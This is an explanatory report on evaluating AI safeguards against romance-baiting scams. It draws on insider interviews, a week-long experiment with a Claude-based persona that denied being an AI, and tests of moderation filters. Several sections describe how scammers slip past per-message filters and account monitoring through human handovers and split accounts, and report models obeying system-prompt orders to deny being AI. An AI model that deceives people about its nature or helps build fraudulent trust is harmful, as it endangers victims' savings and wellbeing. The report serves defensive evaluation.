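# Testing AI safeguards against deception that builds trust over many sessions

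## How slow deception works and what a safeguard test measures

Romance-baiting is a fraud in which a scammer builds a romantic or friendly bond with a stranger online and then steers that person into a fake investment. The scammer works mostly by text, and nearly every message looks harmless on its own, such as a good-morning, a question about lunch, or some sympathy after a bad day at the office. Over two months, a thousand of these messages can build the trust that the scammer later uses to steal the person's savings.

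Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can easily write messages like these. Their developers prohibit fraud and have built safeguards against misuse, but many of these safeguards check for openly harmful content, such as a threat or a request for help with a crime. A scam that stays friendly until its last days contains little of this content. How to test a safeguard against such a scam depends on how the scammers organise it and which parts of the work they give to a model.

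### The stages of the scam

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) divides romance-baiting into "hook" (contact), "line" (trust-building) and "sinker" (extraction).

In the contact stage, workers message strangers in bulk, often pretending to have the wrong number or using a dating profile set up for the purpose. They find out early how much each target earns and how lonely the target is, and they drop people who have little money, answer slowly or remain suspicious. They then move promising targets to an encrypted messaging app, out of reach of the original site's moderators.

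The trust-building stage takes up most of the time. The worker writes every day, mirrors the target's interests, shares an invented past and gradually mentions successful investments. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system for engaging with such scammers, describes conversations that can last weeks or months. Some scams are much faster. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News, reports that Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, whom traffickers took to a scam centre in Myanmar, was given four days per victim. An evaluator who simulates only two-month courtships would miss these faster scams.

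In the extraction stage, the target joins a fraudulent investment platform, sees small gains and often manages to withdraw some real money, which makes the platform seem credible. The scammers then press the target to invest more, and demand invented fees when the target tries to get the money out. Losses often reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Adults who groom children for sexual abuse follow a similar sequence. They make contact, spend a long time giving attention and sharing confidences, and only then turn to the abuse. Once a conversation shows that one party is a child, an adult's flirting or requests for secrecy are warning signs in themselves, but flirting between two adults is ordinary, so a safeguard must rely on other evidence.

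### What insiders reported

Most of what researchers know about the division of labour inside scam compounds comes from people who worked there. Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and 5 victims. They found the insiders through charities, survivor networks and their own field contacts, and interviewed only people who were safe and stable enough to talk. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The victims came from a Chinese peer-support group.

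The best-known figure from these interviews is that 87% of staff do contact and trust-building work. It describes one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, which the researchers mapped from insiders' accounts, floor plans sketched by trafficking victims and staffing data confirmed by personnel officers. The other 13% handled extraction, management, money laundering and technical systems. The paper's abstract applies the 87% to scam labour in general, but one division is not enough evidence for that. The figure also only counts how many people do each kind of work, not how well a model would do it.

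Broader evidence supports the handover between stages. Low-level workers build the relationship, and senior people take over once the target trusts the persona, because a clumsy extraction can waste weeks of preparation. The main text attributes this account to all 145 insiders, while the codebook in the appendix lists 127 who described systematic handovers. By either count, handovers were the normal arrangement among the people interviewed.

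From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 insiders interviewed in that period reported daily use of ChatGPT. Workers used it to polish rough drafts into a particular voice, such as that of an upper-class professional, to translate into languages they did not speak, and to write fitting replies to victims' messages. Thirty of the 34 said they were instructed to connect through a VPN, which hides a user's location. More ambitious uses, such as one worker running several chats at once with model-written replies, came up in fewer than 35% of these interviews. Nobody reported a model that ran the whole trust-building stage alone. The main reason insiders gave was that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for the model. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the paper's authors, gave WIRED another reason, which is that the compounds also collect ransoms for the people they hold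 (Greenberg, 2026, *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*).

The 34 workers were not a random sample, so their unanimous answers do not show that more than nine in ten scam workers used ChatGPT every day, as they would if the sample had been random. The researchers chose people for what they knew, and those who had escaped and reached a charity were easier to find than those still inside or those who had joined willingly and stayed. The compounds were all in Southeast Asia. Low-level workers also saw little of the end of the scam. One reported passing the account to another team once the relationship was stable, and not knowing how that team got the money. Testimony about how the money was taken therefore comes mainly from the 30 senior interviewees and the 5 victims.

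Other evidence supports the central finding about AI. Using tens of thousands of leaked files, the Associated Press found specialised scam software built on American models, mainly ChatGPT and Gemini. Koorimannil, who used such software, said he chatted with more than 100 people at once on a typical shift. That is a much larger use of AI than the small pilots described in the earlier interviews, though the gap may reflect differences between compounds as much as change over time.

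### Assisting and performing

A model assists a scam when a person runs the deception and uses the model for parts of it, such as translating messages, improving phrasing or drafting replies. It performs the scam when it runs the persona itself, reading the target's messages and answering them with no person in between. OpenAI (2025) described a clear case of assistance, in which a cluster of accounts, apparently in Cambodia, translated and generated short comments in Japanese, Chinese and English for a romance-baiting scam. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reported a mixture of the two, in which a network posing as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia combined manual prompting of ChatGPT with an automated chatbot.

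The distinction matters to an evaluator because the company that runs the model has different records in each case. With an assisting model, the company has only what the worker pastes in from a messaging app, perhaps one message in ten, mixed up with fragments from other targets. A performing model gives the company nearly the whole conversation, along with the system prompt, which is the standing instructions that the operator (whoever deploys the model in a product) writes and the person chatting does not see. In a scam the operator is the criminal, and the system prompt may contain the false identity and an order to deny being an AI.

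Even when a model performs the deception, the demand for money may never pass through it, because a human scammer can take over at the end. This switch removes the most obvious evidence, but the false identity, the order to deceive and the same life story told to dozens of people all remain on the AI company's servers. Mirsky therefore went too far in telling Greenberg that the switch "completely bypasses any vendor safeguards". Testing is needed to show whether any safeguard uses the remaining evidence.

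A chatbot that manipulates its own user without being told to is a separate failure, with different causes and tests.

### What each safeguard can see

In an invented case of assistance, a scam worker uses one chatbot account for three weeks and opens a new session each morning. A session is one continuous conversation with the model, and it includes nothing from earlier sessions unless a memory feature supplies stored facts from them. In the first week, the worker asks for a Spanish translation of a friendly note from "Elena" to a widower. In the second, the worker pastes in the widower's message about his late wife and asks for a warm reply, then asks for a reply to another man, to whom Elena has given a different country of birth and career. In the third, the worker asks the chatbot to make a paragraph about a cousin's luck with a trading app sound more casual. A manager then takes over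 on the messaging app and asks for money without using AI.

The first safeguard is the model's own refusal. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and the model can draw on the whole current session. In the second week, it could notice the two Elenas and decline, or ask what the replies are for. In the first and third weeks, it sees only requests for translation and light editing, which honest people often make.

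The next safeguard is the per-message filter, a separate program that judges each message without the rest of the conversation. Such filters are simple to add to a product and can catch messages that are harmful in themselves, but no message in this case is. This fits the finding by Gressel and colleagues that commercial filters correctly caught none of their simulated romance-baiting dialogues.

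A conversation-level classifier evaluates a whole conversation, or each new message in the context of earlier ones. It can therefore compare the two Elenas. But the trading app comes up a week later in another session, so the classifier never evaluates the false identity and the talk of investments together.

A user-level monitor analyses one account's activity across all its sessions, which is enough to reveal the pattern: one persona, at least two targets, contradictory biographies and a turn towards money. It still has no access to anything the worker wrote by hand or to the manager's demand. If the worker spreads the same requests over four accounts, no single account shows the full pattern. To run such a monitor, the company also has to retain and analyse the histories of all its honest users, which intrudes on their privacy.

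Account enforcement means warning, restricting or banning users the company suspects. Investigators can use evidence from outside the conversations, such as connection data or a tip from another firm. In the 2025 case, Meta had identified related activity on its own platform. In a July 2026 report, OpenAI described banning a coordinated network of accounts that it traced to the area of Poipet, a Cambodian city that public reporting links to scam compounds. People whose account is banned can try to open another. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, also lists access safeguards, which reserve stronger or less guarded models for vetted users.

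### What a test measures

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* defines misuse safeguards as technical measures that developers use to prevent people from eliciting harmful information or actions from a model. Several quantities are relevant to whether they succeed, and a safeguard can score well on one and badly on another.

Willingness is how often the model does what the scammer asks. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, measures it in two ways in the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a public report on the model's testing. The first uses single prompts in seven languages across 16 policy areas. Without a system prompt, the model responded harmlessly to 96.34% of the harmful prompts. The seven languages do not include Spanish, Portuguese, Italian or Cantonese, all of which insiders said they used on victims. The second uses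 longer conversations, for which experts specify a persona and tactics and another Claude model plays the user. A conversation passes only if Opus 5 behaves appropriately throughout. On child safety, the model scored 100% on single harmful prompts and 86% on these conversations. The conversation score rose to 99% with the system prompt from Anthropic's own chat product. The conversations are designed to be harder, so length alone may not explain the lower score, but a tester who had used only single prompts would have missed the drop.

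Anthropic told Greenberg that it also runs a romance-scam evaluation before every launch, and that Opus 5 responded appropriately throughout 97% of the simulated conversations. Gressel's team objected that the simulated conversations probably include the appeal for a fake investment, which is much easier to recognise than the weeks of conversation before it. Greenberg's article calls the 97% a detection rate, but as Anthropic described it, the figure measures the model's willingness, meaning how it behaves in the conversation. The system card's results also leave out the real-time probes and offline monitoring that Anthropic applies in production.

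Ability is how well the model carries out the deception once it complies. A model that agrees to play Elena but can't hold anyone's interest adds little to the danger. Only human responses measure ability directly, as in the week-long experiment where participants trusted a model's persona more than a human partner. Testers should compare the model with what scammers already have, whether that is a trained worker or a model without safeguards.

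The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that a safeguard flags, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it wrongly flags. Both rates mean little unless the tester specifies whether a case is a message, a session, an account or a whole relationship. For example, a low false positive rate per message can produce a high rate per conversation. If a filter wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless messages and its errors are independent, it will flag 63% of harmless conversations that are a thousand messages long.

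The rarity of scammers makes this worse. Suppose 100 accounts in a million belong to scammers, and a monitor catches 90 of them with a false positive rate of 1%. It also flags 9,999 innocent accounts, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is right. Some of those innocent people will be long-distance couples who need a translator, or novelists writing about a con man. A fair test therefore includes matched benign controls, which are innocent conversations made as similar as possible to the harmful ones. Measurements alone can't determine how many false alarms to accept in exchange for catching more scammers. The AI Security Institute argues that setting thresholds on such measures for a given level of risk would let developers decide openly whether to release a model and to whom.

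Time to detection is the number of messages, sessions or days before the safeguard raises a flag, along with the stage the scam has reached by then. The calculation must include cases the safeguard never flags, because averaging only the flagged cases makes a weak monitor look fast. Speed matters because trust is hard to undo. Linderman (2026), in *She knew he wasn’t real. She was in love with him anyway*, describes Jean Booth, who was waiting for a boyfriend she had never met or spoken to on the phone, though part of her knew he would not come. That night he wrote that he was stuck and in danger, and asked her for money again.

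## A week-long experiment with human participants

Besides interviewing scam-compound insiders, Gressel and colleagues ran an experiment to test how well a model could build trust. For a week in early 2025, 22 volunteers texted with two partners, believing both were people. One was an AI agent, a language model connected to software that lets it act on its own over time. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

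The volunteers trusted the AI more than the human, and more of them agreed to its request. The evidence for the difference in trust is fairly solid for such a small study, but the evidence that more people agreed to the AI's request is much weaker.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers recruited 36 volunteers from the first author's university community and the networks around it. Four took part in a pilot and 32 enrolled in the main study. Ten of the 32 withdrew, which left 14 women and 8 men from 12 countries, most of them with a bachelor's or master's degree. The researchers told participants that the study was about how people form relationships online, and asked them to chat with each partner on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day, using only text.

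Every volunteer talked to both partners, so the researchers could compare two ratings from the same person. This paired design suits small samples because how trusting a person is shifts both ratings in the same direction, and so has less effect on the difference between them.

The human partners came from the same university and did the job as part of their normal duties, after six hours of training over two days. Greenberg reports that the researchers described the human texter as an expert in romance scams, but the paper describes only this training.

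The AI partner ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while OpenAI's GPT-4o summarised the chats and replaced it during outages. The researchers gave the AI partner a persona and life story, summaries of each earlier day's conversation, and software that imitated the timing and style of human texting. They also instructed it to deny being an AI. Both partners followed a similar seven-day plan drawn from scammers' playbooks, though the conversations stayed platonic.

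### The trust scores

At the end of the week, before learning that one partner was an AI, the volunteers rated each partner on a scale from 1 to 5. The questions came from published questionnaires and covered emotional trust (for example, whether the volunteer could confide in the partner), reliability, trust in online conversation, and feelings of connection. Greenberg reports an average score of 3.78 for the AI and 3.31 for the human.

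Gressel and colleagues compared the scores with a paired t-test, which gave p = 0.007. If people trusted the two kinds of partner equally, a gap at least this large would appear in about 7 of every 1,000 such experiments. These figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.14 to 0.80 points, so the AI's true advantage could be slight or close to a whole point.

The gap was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004) and connection (p = 0.020). The AI also scored higher for reliability and online trust, but chance could more easily explain those differences (p = 0.076 and 0.085). In their comments, the volunteers likewise praised the AI as a good listener and pleasant company. The results don't show whether they would also have believed the AI about something that mattered, such as an investment.

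Volunteers sent between 70% and 80% of their messages to the AI. The researchers take this as a sign of greater interest, and it probably is in part. But the agent also answered within minutes and tried to restart conversations that had gone quiet, and a partner that does this will get more messages even from people with no preference. This persistence would still help a scammer, but it means the experiment can't separate the quality of the AI's messages from the amount of attention it gave.

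Only one volunteer worked out unprompted that a partner was an AI. Several others had doubts, but nearly all of them accepted the agent's excuses. When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI and asked which one it was, 20 of the 22 chose correctly. The researchers attribute this to hindsight bias, in which people reinterpret oddities they had explained away at the time.

The instructions probably contributed too. The researchers had told the volunteers that both partners were people, so they had little reason to look for a machine. Guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers, so the conversations must have contained clues. A warning might therefore help some scam targets, although the experiment did not test warnings, and a real target would have no second partner for comparison.

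### The request on day seven

The human partners asked volunteers to install a puzzle game, and the AI asked them to try a productivity app. The researchers report that 46% agreed to the AI's request and 18% to the human partners' request. With 22 volunteers, that must mean 10 and 4 people.

The paper calls this difference significant but reports no statistical test for it. The abstract Gressel and colleagues published with the USENIX Security conference in August 2026 also gives a p-value for trust but not for compliance.

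Since every volunteer received both requests, a paired test is again the right one. It leaves out anyone who agreed to both requests or refused both, because those people did not favour either partner. Among the rest, if the type of partner made no difference, each person would be as likely to have agreed only to the AI as only to the human, like a coin toss. The calculation therefore depends on how many volunteers agreed to both requests, and the paper does not report that number. There are five possibilities:

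| Agreed to both | Agreed only to the AI | Agreed only to the human | Exact two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.18 |

In the top row, all six people who agreed to just one request agreed to the AI's. If they had been equally likely to agree to either one, the chance of all six making the same choice would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03. The result passes the usual threshold of 0.05 only in this case, where everyone who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's. That could have happened, since some people agree to most requests, but a single exception raises p to 0.07. The researchers could settle the question by publishing how many people agreed to both requests.

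The AI may still have had an advantage, but the sample was too small to measure one reliably. If the true rates were 46% and 18%, and a volunteer's two answers were unrelated, a study would need roughly 50 people for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted fraud, nevertheless cites the two percentages as "direct empirical evidence" that generative AI already outperforms human operators.

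The requests also differed in ways that may have favoured the AI. The AI persona began talking on day five about helping a friend improve the productivity app, so its request on day seven sounded like a small favour to someone the volunteer knew. The human partners used a different pretext. The researchers told Greenberg that two identical requests would have made volunteers suspicious. That is a good reason to use two apps, but they could have swapped the apps and pretexts for half of the volunteers. Any difference in appeal would then have evened out between the AI and human partners.

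Both rates may also be higher than a stranger could achieve, because the partners introduced themselves as part of the study team. Volunteers could reasonably assume that a university study would not send them a dangerous app, an assurance that someone who meets a scammer through a wrong-number text doesn't have.

### How far the results apply to real scams

Ten participants, nearly a third of those who enrolled, did not finish. The researchers attribute the withdrawals to lack of time or interest and say that none resulted from harm. But the study consisted of chatting to two partners, so some participants may have lost interest because of the partners. If all ten had stayed and refused both requests, the compliance rates would have been 31% and 12.5%, and the p-values would not have changed. If some left because they found the AI odd or tiresome, its trust score is too high.

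Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that the 15-minute daily minimum kept people talking who might otherwise have stopped replying. The experiment therefore can't show whether an AI would hold a stranger's attention in the first days, when many targets drop out. The researchers add that volunteers often talked for longer than the minimum.

The researchers concede that the colleagues who served as human partners lacked a scammer's months of practice, and they call the human results a conservative estimate of what a criminal syndicate can do. A fairer comparison might therefore shrink the AI's lead, but it might also widen it, because workers in scam compounds handle dozens of conversations at once, often in a language they barely speak. Settling this would require a comparison with messages from real scammers, whom the researchers could not ethically employ.

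They also defend the length of the study, arguing that the trust-building stage often needs to produce only enough trust for the handover to a senior colleague. A week may be enough in the fastest scams. In slower ones, an agent would have to keep its story consistent for weeks longer, and the agent in the experiment was already forgetting a volunteer's name and introducing itself twice.

The researchers also argue that a real scam might succeed more often because university volunteers know more about technology than typical victims. But the volunteers had good reason to trust a university study, which suggests that a real scam might succeed less often.

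The models used in the study are now old. Anthropic told Greenberg that the Claude version tested is no longer available and that the company has since deployed new systems for detecting fraud. Newer models probably converse better, but they may also refuse the task more often, so a repeat of the experiment would have to record refusals as well as trust.

Finally, nobody risked any money. Installing a free app is very different from sending savings to an investment site, and the researchers say that their compliance figures reflect "functional trust rather than predicted financial loss".

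### Experiments with money and larger samples

A much larger experiment did put money at stake. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Their nine studies covered public policy, finance and health.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first group talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as steering people towards a risky fund, and instructions to use manipulative tactics. The second talked to a model that had a hidden goal but instructions not to deceive. The control group read one-sided information cards and did not use AI. Afterwards, participants could stake some of their bonus pay on their decision.

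In the finance studies, participants could keep or invest an extra bonus of about a dollar. Those who had talked to either version of the model were more likely to invest than those who had read the cards. In the policy and health studies, the AI had no significant effect on what people did with their money. The size of the effect also varied by country, and India differed from the other two on most measures. An experiment with 22 volunteers from one university network can't detect such differences, even if the volunteers come from 12 countries.

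Akbulut and colleagues also counted manipulative tactics in the policy conversations, such as appeals to fear or guilt. The model used at least one tactic in 30.3% of its replies when it was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was not. Yet it changed people's minds about equally often in both cases. Participants were even less likely to adopt the model's view when it had appealed to fear or guilt, although this is only a correlation. A safeguard that flags manipulative phrases could therefore miss some of the most persuasive conversations.

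These experiments neither confirm nor refute the week-long one. Each participant had a single chat, which could be as short as five exchanges, and nobody formed a relationship. The experiments also had no human persuader for comparison. The researchers list companionship and romance among the settings that still need testing.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) does include human persuaders. Its researchers put some participants in pairs, chose at random which of the two would try to persuade the other, and compared these human persuaders with a model in the same role. They used pilot data to set a goal of 50 targets (the people being persuaded) in each condition, and analysed results from 263. This experiment also took only one session, but choosing human persuaders at random and planning the sample size would both improve a test of slow deception.

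### Studies lasting a month or longer

Other researchers have followed people's attachment to AI over a longer period, without hiding that it was AI. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week randomised trial with 2,028 UK adults, 89% of whom finished. Participants talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and relationship-seeking.

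Participants rated the model after every conversation. At first, they found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a scale of 0 to 100, but by the twentieth session the difference was only 4 points. Participants' sadness when conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week across all versions. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. A single survey on day seven can't detect such opposing trends, so the trust scores from the week-long experiment are weak evidence of how much people would trust the AI after two months.

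Kirk and colleagues also measured behaviour by letting participants spend some of their own time saying goodbye to the model at the end of the month, and 44% did so. The odds were about twice as high as in a separate group who had talked to it only once, though the researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random. Moderate warmth produced the strongest attachment, and the warmest version put some people off, so an evaluator who tests only the warmest version could underestimate the risk. The trial did not test obedience, because participants received no requests from the model.

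*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to do an activity without AI. It cites earlier evidence that relationships between people and AI take about a week of regular contact to form. If the same is true when people believe the AI is human, the experiment by Gressel's team was long enough for a bond to form but too short to show whether it would last.

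The main difficulty in a year-long study is keeping participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports on 1,182 users of the chatbot service Character.AI, of whom only 439 answered the second survey about a year later. It links sustained chatbot companionship with lower well-being, through less contact with other people, but the study is observational, so it can't show that the chatbot was the cause. The researchers kept the 108 returning participants who had stopped using chatbots, and checked that leaving them out did not change the results. They also corrected statistically for the people who dropped out, whereas Gressel's team analysed only the people who finished.

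### The ethics of deceiving participants

Gressel and colleagues did not tell volunteers about the AI in advance, because then they could not have tested whether it would pass as human. The volunteers agreed to take part knowing that the researchers could not disclose everything. An ethics board approved the deception because it judged that the risk was no greater than in everyday online messaging, that disclosure would have defeated the study's purpose, and that no honest alternative would work. The board also required an immediate debrief, after which volunteers could have their data deleted.

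The researchers screened volunteers for distress before the study began. Software then scanned the chats for worrying words, and a member of staff read them twice a day. The study also had rules for pausing or stopping a conversation and for referring the volunteer to counselling. The researchers report no adverse events.

The comparison with everyday messaging is questionable. Few people who chat online meet a partner who is following a plan from scammers' playbooks, and the deception went beyond concealing the use of AI. The persona won sympathy by pretending to be ill and talking about an invented bereavement. After the debrief, one volunteer wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real". Gressel told Greenberg that some people were "blown away", and Greenberg writes that many reacted with shock or even denial.

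Being open about the AI would not have removed the risk of attachment. Kirk and colleagues estimated that one additional person would show signs of dependency for every 11 who had emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking model rather than political conversations with a distant one. Participants had given informed consent, and the researchers monitored their welfare throughout.

Akbulut and colleagues deceived their participants too, with made-up charities, funds and food supplements. Their debrief included a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to check that people had understood. A similar quiz would suit a week-long study, where a volunteer may not want to believe that a friend was invented. A two-month experiment would be closer to a real scam but harder to justify, because volunteers would have much longer to grow attached to the invented friend.

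## Filters that judge one message at a time

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether commonly used moderation tools could detect romance-baiting. They used Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API as per-message filters. Llama Guard caught nearly every tax scam in the test, but none of the three tools correctly identified any romance-baiting dialogue.

### The filter test

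The researchers could not ethically send real victims' chats to outside companies, so they had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write 250 seven-day dialogues between a scammer and a target, with 30 to 50 turns a day. The dialogues covered contact and trust-building and stopped before extraction. GPT-4.1 checked that each one contained typical romance-baiting tactics, and three human experts reviewed 40% of them for accuracy. The researchers kept only the dialogues rated valid.

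For comparison, GPT-4.1 also wrote tax scams, e-commerce scams (in which the scammer pretends to have overpaid and demands the difference back) and neutral chats. The researchers ran each tool at its default settings on every message, and counted a dialogue as flagged if the tool flagged any of its messages.

| Dialogues (250 of each) | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
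| Tax scams | 97.6% (no flags mistaken) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| E-commerce scams | 75.6% (2.65% of flags mistaken) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% (all mistaken) | 18.8% (all mistaken) | 1.6% (all mistaken) |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% (all mistaken) | 0.4% (all mistaken) | 0.0% |

OpenAI's tool flagged 47 of the romance-baiting dialogues (18.8%), but when the researchers inspected them, they found that every flagged message was harmless. For example, the tool classed one message containing the words "I'm rooting for your awkwardness" as harassment. The paper's abstract counts only correct detections, so it gives the filters' detection rate as 0.0%. The paper labels its figures for mistaken flags "FPR", but they are the share of flags that were wrong, not a false positive rate in the usual sense.

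A mistaken flag could still be useful if it led a human reviewer to open the chat and notice the scam. But the reviewer would also receive flags on chats between innocent couples who tease each other, and the test doesn't show how many. The low flag rate for ordinary chats is little help in estimating that number, because those chats were neutral in tone and may have been much shorter. If OpenAI's tool makes mistakes at a constant rate per message, flagging 18.8% of dialogues with about 280 messages each means roughly one mistake per 1,300 messages. At that rate, it would flag 0.4% of chats with five or six messages. A matched control for this test would use harmless flirtatious chats of about 280 messages each.

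Llama Guard's result is the most informative because the tool did detect other frauds. Gressel and colleagues explain that tax and e-commerce scams trigger its categories for non-violent crime, privacy and specialised advice, while friendly and supportive messages do not. The other two tools mainly detect toxic language and caught no scams of any kind, so their failure on romance-baiting shows only that a toxicity filter can't serve as a fraud filter. However, some developers may be relying on one for this.

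The machine-written dialogues are a more serious weakness. Real scammers may send sexual messages or mention cryptocurrency early, which would give a filter more to detect. But the researchers told GPT-4.1 to include the hallmark tactics, so the dialogues may contain more warning signs than real ones do. Testing on real chats could show whether the results hold, at least for Llama Guard, which researchers can run on their own computers without sending anything to a company. *PreScam* (2026) has already turned user-submitted reports into 11,573 structured scam conversations. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) used a public collection of romance-fraud chats to test a tool that reads whole dialogues.

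The test also covered only the tools that AI companies offer to outside developers, not the monitoring they run on their own services. Gressel and colleagues did not check whether a scammer using ChatGPT or Claude for weeks would lose the account. OpenAI has banned scam networks, so it must have other ways of finding them. The abstract's conclusion that "existing defenses remain inadequate" is therefore broader than the test supports. The researchers reported their findings to Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in August 2025, and any of the four may have changed its safeguards since.

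### Newer moderation models

One later result looks much better. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the original study, tested Llama Guard 4 on romance-baiting dialogues and closely related innocent ones. It reports that Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged 3% of the innocent dialogues and had a balanced accuracy of 0.94, which is the average of the share of scams caught and the share of innocent dialogues left alone. The OpenAI and Perspective tools both scored 0.50, the same as guessing.

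This doesn't show that Llama Guard has learned to recognise trust-building. The researchers joined all the messages of each dialogue into one text, so it wasn't working as a per-message filter. The dialogues also had only 7 to 18 exchanges and included the exploitation stage of the scam, which older filters could already detect in other frauds. Running Llama Guard 4 on the original 250 dialogues, first message by message and then as whole texts, would separate these explanations.

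*HRGuard* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) did test filters on single turns, using 1,000 five-turn conversations that the researchers wrote about manipulation in relationships. In half, the user wants an AI assistant's help to manipulate someone, and in the other half, a possible victim wants advice. They applied three general-purpose filters to replies from four models. Without a filter, the models gave harmful help in 36% to 47% of all the conversations, depending on the model. Llama Guard reduced this to between 23% and 30%, but Google's ShieldGemma and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard made little difference. These conversations should have been easier to catch than a scammer's requests for translation, because the manipulative users ask for increasingly specific help, such as a plan or a way to hide what they are doing.

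General-purpose models may do better than dedicated filters if they can see the earlier messages, but results vary widely. In *Beyond Detection* (Xu, Zafar and colleagues, 2026), five models watched for housing scams turn by turn, and their intervention rates ranged from 0% to 96.3%.

Developers could make a per-message filter more sensitive, but it would then raise more false alarms. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 labeled 28% of the therapy material "unsafe", compared with 2% for OpenAI's tool and 1% for ShieldGemma. About 90% of Llama Guard's "unsafe" verdicts came from its "Specialized Advice" category, which covers financial, medical and legal advice. That category is also one of those that helped Llama Guard catch tax and e-commerce scams, so a developer who switched it off to avoid false alarms on therapy conversations might lose some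 fraud detection.

### How errors add up over a conversation

When one flagged message is enough to flag a conversation, false alarms become more likely as the conversation grows. If a filter wrongly flags a harmless message with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of n harmless messages is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 0.1% and n = 280, about the length of one seven-day dialogue in the test, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.999²⁸⁰, or about 24%. A couple who kept up the same pace for two months would exchange about 2,400 messages and have a 91% chance of at least one false flag. To keep the chance at 1% for a week-long conversation, the filter could wrongly flag only about one message in 28,000.

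Errors in real conversations are unlikely to be independent. A filter that misclassifies one couple's teasing as harassment will probably do so again, while another couple's messages never trigger it. For the same average error rate, the filter then flags fewer innocent conversations than it would if its errors were independent, but it flags some of them repeatedly. The formula is therefore a rough guide, and an evaluator should measure how often the filter flags whole innocent conversations.

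A developer could instead require two flags before acting. If errors are independent, this would lower the false positive rate for 280 messages from 24% to about 3%. But it would also make the filter less likely to catch a scam, and it would help only if scammers' messages triggered the filter more often than innocent ones, which may not be true during the trust-building stage. If a scammer's good-morning message and a boyfriend's are equally likely to trigger the filter, it will flag scams and romances of the same length at the same rate, however many flags the developer requires. Lowering the threshold would flag more of both.

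### Asking the model whether it is human

A single message can expose the deception in one case, when the target asks whether they are talking to an AI and the model says no. The company knows that the speaker is an AI, so a filter on the model's output could detect the lie without any history.

Gressel and colleagues tested whether models would admit to being an AI. They gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 the instructions from their week-long experiment, which told the model to maintain a human persona. They then asked each model five questions, 20 times each, always in a new session. Some questions only asked whether it was a bot or an AI, while others added that deceiving people in this way was unethical or made the person uncomfortable. No model admitted to being an AI in any of the 300 attempts.

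Newer models are often more honest when nobody has told them to lie. *RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark from the AI Security Institute, collected questions from people in 49 countries and tested 17 text models on the direct ones, such as "Are you a bot?". The models played roles such as a customer service agent or a companion, and their instructions didn't say whether to admit being an AI. Claude Haiku 4.5 admitted it 92% of the time, GPT-5.1 86%, Claude Opus 4.6 66%, and the lowest-scoring model 8%. GPT-4o, an older model, admitted it 13% of the time, so the role alone may account for much of its failure to do so in the earlier test.

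A scammer, however, writes the system prompt and can order the model to lie. When *RealityTest* added a one-sentence instruction to the best-performing models, including some speech models, disclosure fell to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from nearly 90% with no role to below 5%. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) had already found rates below 1.5% in six text models under similar instructions. Adding a competing instruction to always disclose raised the rate, but it stayed below 25%. The 2025 results therefore still broadly hold for the situation that matters most in a scam.

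Gausen and colleagues suggest several remedies, including a filter that recognises questions about identity and blocks evasive answers. The filter would judge one message at a time, and a criminal customer would find it hard to remove if the AI company ran it on its own servers. It would not help when a human scammer uses the model only for translation, and it could interrupt people who have knowingly asked for a role-play.

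It would also depend on the target asking. Only 31% of the questions *RealityTest* collected were direct, and people were less likely to ask directly in dating scenarios, perhaps because they didn't want to offend a real match. Many tried to find out in other ways, for example by asking for a video call. Conversation length had no consistent effect on whether a model told the truth, but the longest conversations tested had only 20 turns before the question.

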